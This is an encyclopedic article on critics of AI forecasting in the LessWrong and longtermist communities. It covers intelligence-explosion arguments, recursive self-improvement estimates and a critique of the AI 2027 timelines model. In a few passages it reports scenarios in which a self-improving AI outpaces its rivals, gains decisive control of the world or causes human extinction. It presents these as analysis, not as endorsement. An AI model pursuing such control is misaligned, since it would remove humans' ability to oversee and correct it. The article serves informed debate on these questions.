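# Critics of AI forecasting in the LessWrong and longtermist communities, and the communities' replies

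## The communities, their forecasts and their critics

LessWrong is a public internet forum about reasoning and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, founded it in 2009. The rationalist community, a loose network of people and blogs, grew up around the forum. Its members use probability theory and the psychology of bias to try to reason better, and have no connection with philosophical rationalism. Many also belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good. Many hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority; in strong longtermism, it is the top priority. Writers in these circles have long forecast that AI will transform the world, often within decades and sometimes within years. Critics say the forecasts rest on speculative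 premises, thin data, invented probabilities or a shared ideology.

The communities share people, funders and reading, but belonging to one does not commit a person to the others. Effective altruism began with global health and poverty, and many effective altruists still give mainly to such causes. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a hostile survey of speculation about AI, grants that the movement helped raise the standards for evaluating charities. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* found that the effective altruists in its sample were lukewarm about the movement's turn towards longtermist causes. A forecast that dangerous AI will arrive soon does not depend on longtermism either. Someone who expects it in 2030 has reason to worry about people alive today, however much weight they give to the distant future.

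### A short history

Yudkowsky founded the oldest of the organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. By MIRI's own account, the founders wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, which is nearly the reverse of the institute's present aim. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that such a system might not share humane values, and the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the aims that people would want it to.

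The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), the institute's outreach included a group blog, Overcoming Bias, which began in November 2006. Its main contributors were Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate. In February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the initial content of LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

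Those posts, later called the Sequences, are mostly about human reasoning. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky wrote them because he had made less progress on AI safety than he wanted and set out to teach the reasoning skills he thought the research required. The forum was busiest from 2011 to 2013. Scott Alexander, who now writes Astral Codex Ten, and other prominent writers then left for their own blogs, and some people declared the site dead. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, a team led by Oliver Habryka took over its administration in 2017.

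In 2009, Bostrom began a book on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or to its long-term potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that brought the subject to readers well beyond the forums. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success. According to Sandberg, the institute's most important funder was eventually Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, which gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after years of friction with Oxford's philosophy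 faculty.

Open Philanthropy also produced its own forecasts. Between 2020 and 2023 its researchers, among them Ajeya Cotra, Joseph Carlsmith and Tom Davidson, published long reports on when AI might transform the economy, how fast the change might happen and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. For most of its history the organisation worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving to reflect its growing work with other donors (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025), but the AI reports carry the old name.

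Two later publications reached much wider audiences. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, made the moral case for longtermism to general readers in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a narrative of the next few years in AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, led the work. His co-authors included the forecaster Eli Lifland, and Alexander helped with the writing. In the story, coding systems speed up AI research during 2027 and set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and its abilities grow at a runaway pace. Superintelligence arrives by early 2028. The group supported the story with a quantitative model.

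### What the forecasters predict, and what they fear

Forecasters in these communities do not all predict the same event. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, though authors define it differently. The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts use a demanding definition, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By contrast, a commenter under *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a set of informal polls on the EA Forum, said that some people already call o3, an OpenAI model, AGI. *AI 2027* uses a narrower milestone, the superhuman coder, which is an AI that can do any coding task the best company engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Two people who give different dates for AGI may therefore expect the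 same technical progress but define the term differently.

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, usually given as probabilities spread over years. Each probability is a credence, a measure of how strongly a person believes something. Forecasters commonly summarize the spread by its median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. The spread tends to have a long tail of late dates, because arrival cannot come earlier than today but may come very late. The mode, the single most likely year, then falls before the median.

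Some of the evidence comes from measurements such as a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. Other evidence comes from a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to judge how likely a new case is. The choice of class for AGI is disputed, since earlier computing projects, industrial revolutions and failed prophecies suggest very different answers. Some of the people who weigh such evidence are superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

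In this debate, a forecasting "optimist" is someone who expects AI to become very capable soon, whatever they think of the consequences. Many optimists fear those consequences. How quickly AI gains ability is a separate question from whether its makers will know how to control it, but the less time they have, the worse their chances look. MIRI is the extreme case. Its leadership grew more concerned in 2017 that smarter-than-human AI might come relatively soon, and by 2020 it had become pessimistic that alignment research would succeed in time. MIRI now calls human extinction the default outcome and holds that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether".

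The communities' forecasts combine promise with alarm. A critic who shows that AI will arrive late weakens both, but an argument that only the danger is exaggerated does not challenge the forecast of how soon AI will arrive.

### How far the forecasters disagree

The best dated record of individual views is the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists the median AGI dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland held at various times.

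| When the forecast was made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In 2021 the two men's forecasts were about thirty years apart. By April 2025 the gap had shrunk to three years, mostly because Lifland had changed his, and both men later pushed their dates back. Lifland's 2021 forecast roughly followed the published odds of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

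Kokotajlo's figure for 2018 was reconstructed from a 30% probability for 2040 that he had entered on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Other entries in the full record are forecasts of different but related events, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs or a "point of no return". The record is therefore good evidence that the views moved a long way, but weaker evidence of exactly how much they moved at any one step.

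*AI 2027* described a faster timeline than its authors' median forecasts. Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped to 2028 while the group was writing, but that the story stayed in 2027 because he still thought that year the most likely. Other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, faster than most of what the group expected but not something it could rule out. Newspapers later compared the old most likely year with new medians, and so reported a larger retreat than had taken place. According to the AI Futures Project's figures, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026.

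The views of the wider membership are harder to measure. In *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, the median respondent put AGI at 2035 on the EA Forum and 2030 on LessWrong. For the singularity, roughly the onset of runaway technological change, the EA Forum's median was earlier, at 2038 or 2039 against 2040 on LessWrong. About 15% of the EA Forum's respondents expected AGI by 2030. The pollster suspected that people who work on AI were more likely to vote and had shorter timelines, so effective altruists as a whole probably expect AGI later than the poll suggests. The commenter who mentioned o3 put the chance of AGI by 2035 at far below 1 in 10,000 and saw no way to name a median year. A criticism that applies to Kokotajlo's 2022 dates may therefore not apply to Karnofsky's 2021 odds at all.

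### Who the critics are

Among the philosophers, David Thorstad has written the most sustained criticism. He once worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a research centre for longtermist questions. He examines the arguments premise by premise, asking what support a claim about an intelligence explosion or far-future benefits would need and whether anyone has provided it.

AI and computer-science researchers raise different objections, based on what they know of the systems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that today's dominant methods lack abilities that general intelligence needs. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, doubts that anyone understands intelligence well enough to forecast an artificial version of it. Grba quotes her 2019 judgement that without such insight, speculation about superintelligence stays "in the realm of science fiction". Arvind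 Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on how slowly working systems come into use across the economy, so a person could accept their case and still expect very capable AI within a few years.

A third set of writers asks why people believe the forecasts and who benefits from that belief. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, trace the forecasts to a family of older techno-utopian ideologies, which they label TESCREAL. Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, attacks the technology industry's visions of the future on scientific and political grounds. Grba similarly argues that AGI's prophets lend the AI industry an undeserved air of authority. His paper also makes a separate argument about evidence, that AGI would be a unique event and forecasters therefore have no precedents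 on which to calibrate.

The last critics are insiders and near-insiders, who share much of the communities' method and often their concern about AI, so they are hard to dismiss as ignorant of the literature or hostile to the people who wrote it. The pseudonymous physicist titotal publishes detailed criticism of AI forecasts on the EA Forum itself, and people there act on it. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, a post about a panel of AI experts, readers objected that the Forecasting Research Institute had presented answers as probabilities although the survey had not asked for any. The institute changed the wording of its report, and a commenter credited titotal with an important part in this. Ben Garfinkel worked on AI governance at FHI and later came to doubt the classic arguments for AI risk. Hanson has disputed Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden leap by a single system since they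 wrote for the same blog. Nuño Sempere is a professional forecaster from the same forecasting team as Lifland.

The boundaries between the four groups are not sharp, since Thorstad and Torres both know the longtermist world from the inside. The critics also disagree about when to expect AGI. Some expect it within the century, others think nobody can give a useful numerical estimate, and a few doubt that the term refers to anything definite.

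### The charges

Critics challenge both the evidence for the forecasts and the forecasters themselves. A charge about motive cannot show that a forecast is false, because a person with something to gain may still be right. It still carries some weight, because much of a timeline rests on personal judgement that outsiders cannot reproduce, and they have reason to ask how that judgement was formed. Lifland, for example, writes in his notes for the AI Futures Project that in 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them. In mid-2024 his own median moved from 2038 to 2035, partly, he believes, because he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines.

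Seven charges concern the evidence:

- Forecasters assume an intelligence explosion and have not shown that AI research by AI would speed up instead of meeting diminishing returns.
- The timelines model behind *AI 2027* fits curves to very few data points, so that the choice of curve does more than the data to fix the date.
- Estimates that start from the computing power of the brain, or of evolution, rely on a comparison that nobody has validated.
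- Even very capable systems would transform the economy slowly, because firms, laws and physical production take time to adapt.
- Estimates of catastrophe multiply one guessed probability by another and give the result a precision that the guesses lack.
- The case for putting AI first lets a small probability of a vast outcome outweigh needs about which people know far more.
- Forecasters can postpone or reinterpret their predictions until no outcome counts against them, and past predictions about AI have a poor record.

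Three concern the forecasters and their surroundings:

- Belief in imminent AGI descends from an ideology, with roots in transhumanism (the hope of remaking human beings through technology), and owes little to evidence.
- Donors and AI companies reward people who say that AI is near and momentous, so money selects for the forecast.
- Members of a small and close-knit community take their dates from one another and mistake the resulting agreement for independent confirmation.

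## Is an intelligence explosion assumed rather than shown?

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

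Most of this argument is easy to accept. A machine that is better than people at everything is also better at designing machines. But the conclusion needs a further premise about speed. If each generation takes longer to design than the one before, or improves on it by less, progress could continue indefinitely and still become very slow. Critics say that believers in an explosion assume this premise without arguing for it, though two philosophers have tried to defend it.

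David Chalmers proposed in 2010 that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. On this proportionality thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its makers can build a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and intelligence rises rapidly if the generations come quickly. As evidence, Chalmers compared the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the gap in their design abilities was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

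Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of optimisation power needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Once an AI does its own design work, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If it rises in proportion and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Bostrom gets an explosion by supposing that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's intelligence, *I*. The rate of change is then *I* divided by 1/*I*, or *I* squared, and growth becomes hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a finite date. In Bostrom's illustration, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite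 at 18. Real growth would stop short of infinity, but the equation includes no limit. Bostrom thought it highly likely that the rise to superintelligence would take between minutes and a few years.

### Thorstad's objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) disputes only the growth assumptions. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach human level. He denies that anyone has given good reason to expect self-improving AI to accelerate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than its makers. A forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 and steady progress afterwards could agree with him.

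Thorstad first argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion bear a heavy burden of proof. Intelligence that grew by 2% a year would need almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and even a doubling every two years would take twenty. Most advocates envision faster growth, sustained across several orders of magnitude. Thorstad considers this so implausible at the outset that a few suggestive facts cannot make it credible. He also points out that fast growth often flattens. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous 1960 model it reached infinity by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

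How much evidence the claim needs depends on what a person considers normal. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, claims that feedback loops could speed up social change by 10 or even 100 times. It includes a chart of long-run economic history showing someone in the present saying "nothing weird ever happens". If the economy has changed pace before, another change is less extraordinary than Thorstad allows. But precedent only raises the starting probability, and defenders still need a mechanism that would keep growth accelerating.

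Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so the same effort later yields less. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. His main example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The law held only because companies kept adding labour and capital. Thorstad argues that replacing researchers with machines would not remove the problem, because it lies in the supply of discoveries.

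Bottlenecks could halt growth even if most of the work speeds up. If engineers can accelerate nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Some bottlenecks are physical. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, and chips are near their limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more densely makes them harder to cool.

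Thorstad's last objection is that ability grows more slowly than its inputs. Transistor counts rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but few people would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that computing power grew exponentially in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, while performance improved only linearly. Part of this contrast comes from the choice of scale. Performance in chess and Go was measured by Elo rating, which is logarithmic, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent.

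### Why Chalmers and Bostrom fall short

Thorstad finds Chalmers's evidence far too slight to overcome these obstacles. Turing is a single case from the first years of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so his example cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers.

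Bostrom suggests that the first emulation of a human brain would be easy to streamline, that an AI could absorb a whole library, and that its owners could run it on more hardware. Thorstad agrees that all three could plausibly cause a burst of progress but sees no reason why the burst should continue as far as superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might be enough, or that an AI might pass a threshold of general reasoning and then apply that reasoning to itself. Thorstad replies that Bostrom is only restating the hope of an explosion, without adding evidence for it.

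Bostrom's hyperbolic curve depends on a historical claim. He asks readers to imagine that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he says is in line with Moore's law and advances in software. If that were so, recalcitrance would have been falling in inverse proportion to capacity. Thorstad rightly objects that the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold and that transistor counts do not measure intelligence. These objections remove the historical support for Bostrom's curve, but growth could still accelerate if some other feedback were strong enough.

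### A worked example

Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if research effort grows fast enough to make up for it. A self-improving AI adds to that effort as it improves. Let *r* be the number of times ability doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research, at a rate proportional to their ability, and the first doubling of the total takes 12 months.

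The next doubling requires twice as much work. If *r* is 2, ability has doubled twice, so the systems are four times as able and finish the work in 6 months, half the time the previous doubling took. If *r* is 1, the systems are twice as able and the work takes the same 12 months. If *r* is 0.5, the systems are only 1.41 times as able and the work takes 17 months. The table continues the calculation, with ability updated once at each step.

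| *r* | Months for the first four doublings of total research | Total time | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 22.5 months | 256 times the start |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 months | 16 times the start |
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 87 months | 4 times the start |

Each step takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, the steps get shorter. For *r* = 2, their total length never exceeds 24 months, no matter how many there are, so growth is again hyperbolic. If *r* is below 1, the steps get longer, and ability still rises without limit but more and more slowly.

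In every row, each doubling of ability takes more research than the last. The diminishing returns Thorstad describes are therefore compatible with an explosion. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a paper on how to measure self-improvement, also observes that improvements can require more work even while progress accelerates in calendar time.

Thorstad's objection that ability lags behind its inputs is more damaging than his evidence that ideas get harder to find. His own figures for chips show why. At Moore's pace, capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort thus went with about five doublings of capacity. Chips would have been a strong candidate for an explosion if twice the transistors could do twice the research, but they plainly cannot.

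### Could software research explode?

Later defenders have shifted their argument from hardware to software, which can improve without new factories. In 2025 Davidson and Thomas Houlden published the fullest model of this kind, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, at Forethought, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism. The model holds computing power fixed. Better AI supplies more labour for AI research, which improves the software and so produces still better AI. Two important parameters are how much software progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, and the return to software research, which determines whether the pace then rises or falls.

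An explosion in this model depends on *r* being above 1 for software, and the evidence for that is thin. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reviewed it in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They found suggestive but very uncertain signs of increasing returns, judged that the claims rested on weak data and misspecified models, and called for targeted experiments. One reader on the EA Forum doubted that such experiments were the right approach and wanted researchers to study the tasks that AI would have to take over and the obstacles to automating them, such as poor generalisation and an inability to keep learning on the job.

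The worry about bottlenecks has a partial answer. Thorstad's tenfold ceiling applies while a tenth of the work cannot be sped up. If that share is only a hundredth, the ceiling is a hundredfold, so much depends on how quickly automation spreads to the remaining tasks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which improvements in one field of research help others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not overturn the result as long as automation advanced fast enough. However, the simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated, which sceptics doubt will happen soon.

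Computing power is the most disputed bottleneck. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on expensive chips, so even a million AI programmers might have to wait for chips to run theirs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power. They fitted two versions of a standard economic model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), a group of nine economists that includes Whitfill and Wu, describe those findings as inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

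Gains from better software might also depend on adding more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that improved algorithms had helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, computing power would limit how much better software could help, so progress would stall if companies stopped adding chips, however many AI researchers they employed.

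### The strength of the loop in 2026

Companies now use AI heavily to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that its own Claude models have begun to accelerate the work. According to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), a news report on that publication, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its programming tool, Claude Code. RSI means recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI helps build better AI. By Anthropic's count, the code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

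Such figures measure how much AI participates in the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic scenarios, cautions that greater participation does not show a sustained process in which each improvement increases the capacity to make the next. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, since an engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries.

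Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to estimate whether the loop can sustain itself. They ask when AI progress would speed up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Good's "unquestionably" does not follow on their account, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck could break the loop even after AI can do all the research.

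Their test multiplies three quantities: the return to research, the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms, and the increase in research effort from more capable AI. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. The worked example above set the last two quantities to 1, whereas the economists try to measure capability's effects. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. The choice of scale does not affect the result, because stretching or squeezing it would change two of the quantities in opposite directions and leave their product the same. The argument therefore does not need to meet Thorstad's demand for a definition on which machines can be a million times more intelligent. The remaining question is how much improvements in AI help research.

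By their figures, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, so each doubling of effort has come with a doubling of efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For this growth to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort again, which works out to an increase of about 15% per point.

To estimate how much effort rose, the economists compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the earlier model gave engineers no clear benefit. For the later period, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is one doubling every 8 points, or about 9% a point. The product of the three quantities is then about 0.56, so the loop falls well short of sustaining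 itself.

This result favours Thorstad for now, but several of its inputs are uncertain. Its authors think the fourfold figure is probably too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. An earlier METR study, from 2025, found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Lower figures would put the loop further below the threshold.

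Other estimates would raise it. The economists use a 2024 study's estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite Ho's estimate of a tenfold annual gain across the whole process of building a model. With Ho's figure in the same formula, the loop needs only one doubling of effort every 9.4 points, so the observed 8 points would be enough. That substitution probably overcorrects, because research effort has also been growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Still, the sign of the answer depends on a quantity whose published estimates differ widely.

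The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that recent gains in capability have helped research more than earlier ones did. In one test, Anthropic compared Claude's choices about how to proceed in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, did better than the researchers in 64% of cases, against 50% for models released in 2025. In METR (2026), a short research note about the paper, two of its authors list several ways an acceleration might fizzle out. They do not consider the evidence for any of these overwhelming and say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

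A burst of acceleration could also end quickly. AI helps most where a program can easily check the result, as in making existing code run faster, and less where researchers must judge whether a new design is promising. If one part of training improves a thousandfold and another necessary part does not, the slow part soon accounts for nearly all the cost of training. Some gains are also limited. Code that already runs at half its theoretical efficiency can get only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a growth spurt. They think that, in the near term, sustained acceleration is more likely in easily checked work than across all useful abilities.

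If a strong feedback loop had already started, AI's measured abilities should be rising faster than before. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, looked for this early in 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* His preferred measure was METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Time horizons had been growing faster since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above that faster trend at the 50% success rate, though well within the margin of error, and about on it at 80%. Todd's check therefore gives little support to a further acceleration at that time. However, time horizons have grown exponentially, which bears on Thorstad's complaint that nobody had offered a plausible measure of performance that does so. Whether task length measures intelligence in his sense is debatable.

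Defenders sometimes treat continued exponential growth as if it were an explosion. *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, a post on the EA Forum, predicts an intelligence explosion "if trends continue at anything like current rates". The post multiplies a fivefold annual rise in training compute by a threefold gain from better algorithms and another threefold gain from improvements after training, for a total of about 45 times a year. But the fivefold rise comes mainly from spending on chips and could stop if money or electricity ran short. Exponential growth also falls short of the explosion Bostrom described. The post gives a reason to expect very capable AI if the trends last, but much less evidence on whether AI will then make them steeper.

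Forecasters remain divided. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters whether growth in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, would triple in pace by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Clark's is about automating AI development, which would not necessarily speed it up.

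### Danger and speed without an explosion

Some people in the communities reply that the dispute matters less than it once did. In the LessWrong discussion of *Evidence on recursive self improvement from current ML*, a commenter argued that human-like AGIs built from language models would probably hold decisive influence over the world before any radical self-improvement began, so managing it would fall to them. Carlsmith and Cotra have also argued that AI could cause a catastrophe without an intelligence explosion.

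Thorstad welcomes such arguments but thinks their proponents have more to prove. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's older argument, sudden growth explains how one system could outpace every rival and take control. Slower growth gives competitors time to catch up and people time to respond. Proponents also need to explain how a less powerful AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Hacking, money and access to weapons are dangerous, but even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably not end humanity or destroy its long-term prospects. And if the danger is distant, today's safety research may not apply to the systems that eventually pose it.

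The objection that AGI is far off is now less persuasive to people who expect it around 2030 on other grounds. The objections about rivals and routes to catastrophe still apply if timelines are short, because predicting when AGI will arrive does not explain how an AI would gain control.

A loop too weak to explode can still bring the dates forward. Suppose human staff and computing power keep growing and the strength of the loop stays at 0.56. Each gain in efficiency then produces a further gain 0.56 times as large, which produces another in the same proportion, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original gain. In this simple model, progress would eventually be more than twice as fast as it would be without the loop. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the size of the speed-up as well as whether it can sustain itself, and assumptions about that size help to set the dates in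 *AI 2027*.

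## Fitting curves to little data: the AI 2027 timelines model

The intelligence explosion in *AI 2027* begins only once AI systems can take over programming, so the story's dates depend on when a superhuman coder arrives. The story puts this in March 2027. To show that the date was plausible, the AI Futures Project published a timelines model with the story in April 2025, a simulation of about 300 lines of code. Its main forecasters were Lifland and Nikola Jurković. In June 2025, titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the model's curves had little support in data or theory and that equally reasonable curves gave dates many years apart.

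### The measurements and the two methods

The timelines model starts from METR's time horizons. METR gives AI models software and research tasks, and measures or estimates how long each task takes skilled people. AI models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to this decline to find each model's horizon. The forecast uses the 80% horizon, which is the task length at which the curve puts a model's success rate at 80%. It was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in the original data.

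The original data had only 11 points, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The horizon doubled about every seven months over the whole period and about every three and a half months in 2024 and 2025, but the second figure is based on very few models. METR fitted a plain exponential and declined to fit anything more complicated.

The scale is rough. According to titotal, the people who set the task times were not top experts and did not know the tasks beforehand. Experts doing familiar work would have been quicker, which would have shortened the AI models' horizons. METR also uses only the times of people who succeeded. Daniel Filan, who then worked at METR, gave an example in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026. If one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task in an hour, and an AI succeeds at it 30% of the time, METR would put the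 AI's 50% horizon below an hour, although the AI does far better than most people.

The simpler of the model's two methods, time-horizon extension, continues the trend to the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurković put that threshold at a month and a half of human work, while Lifland put it at ten years to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks. The method then adds a few months for the system to become fast and cheap enough, since the definition requires it to work 30 times as fast as a human researcher and 30 times as cheaply. Lifland gave a 45% probability that the trend is exponential, 45% that it is "superexponential" (faster than any exponential), and 10% that it is slower than exponential.

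The group preferred its other method, benchmarks and gaps. It first estimates when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning research tasks. It then adds the time needed for AI's time horizon to reach a lower threshold, about half a month of work on well-specified projects with clear feedback. Finally, it adds the forecasters' estimates of how long AI will need to close the remaining gaps between such projects and real research engineering. By titotal's count, extending the time horizon takes about 18 months and closing the gaps takes about two years.

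Both methods include the feedback loop discussed in the previous section, in which better AI speeds up AI research. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI made algorithmic research about 1.1 times as fast at the start, and Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make it 8.5 times as fast. The program raised this multiplier by equal percentages for equal amounts of progress, so it was about 3.1 halfway to the superhuman coder. The program then averaged the multiplier with 1, because it assumed that better algorithms do not increase the supply of computing power.

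The speed-up applied to every curve, so even the one labelled exponential grew faster than exponentially in calendar time. Without the speed-up, Lifland's median date under the benchmarks-and-gaps method was four years later.

The program allowed for uncertainty by drawing most of its inputs at random from ranges the forecasters had chosen and repeating the calculation many times. With Lifland's inputs, the median arrival date was August 2027 under time-horizon extension and December 2028 under benchmarks and gaps.

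### A curve that reaches infinity

The group wrote that each doubling of the time horizon on its superexponential curve takes 10% less time than the one before. Its write-up included no equation, so titotal derived one.

Let *T*0 be the length of the first doubling and *a* the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The doublings take *T*0, *T*0(1 − *a*), *T*0(1 − *a*)² and so on. The first *n* of them add up to

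*t* = *T*0 × [1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*] / *a*

Solving for *n* gives the number of doublings completed by time *t*. The horizon is the starting horizon, *H*0, multiplied by 2^*n*:

*H*(*t*) = *H*0 × (1 − *at*/*T*0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − *a*))

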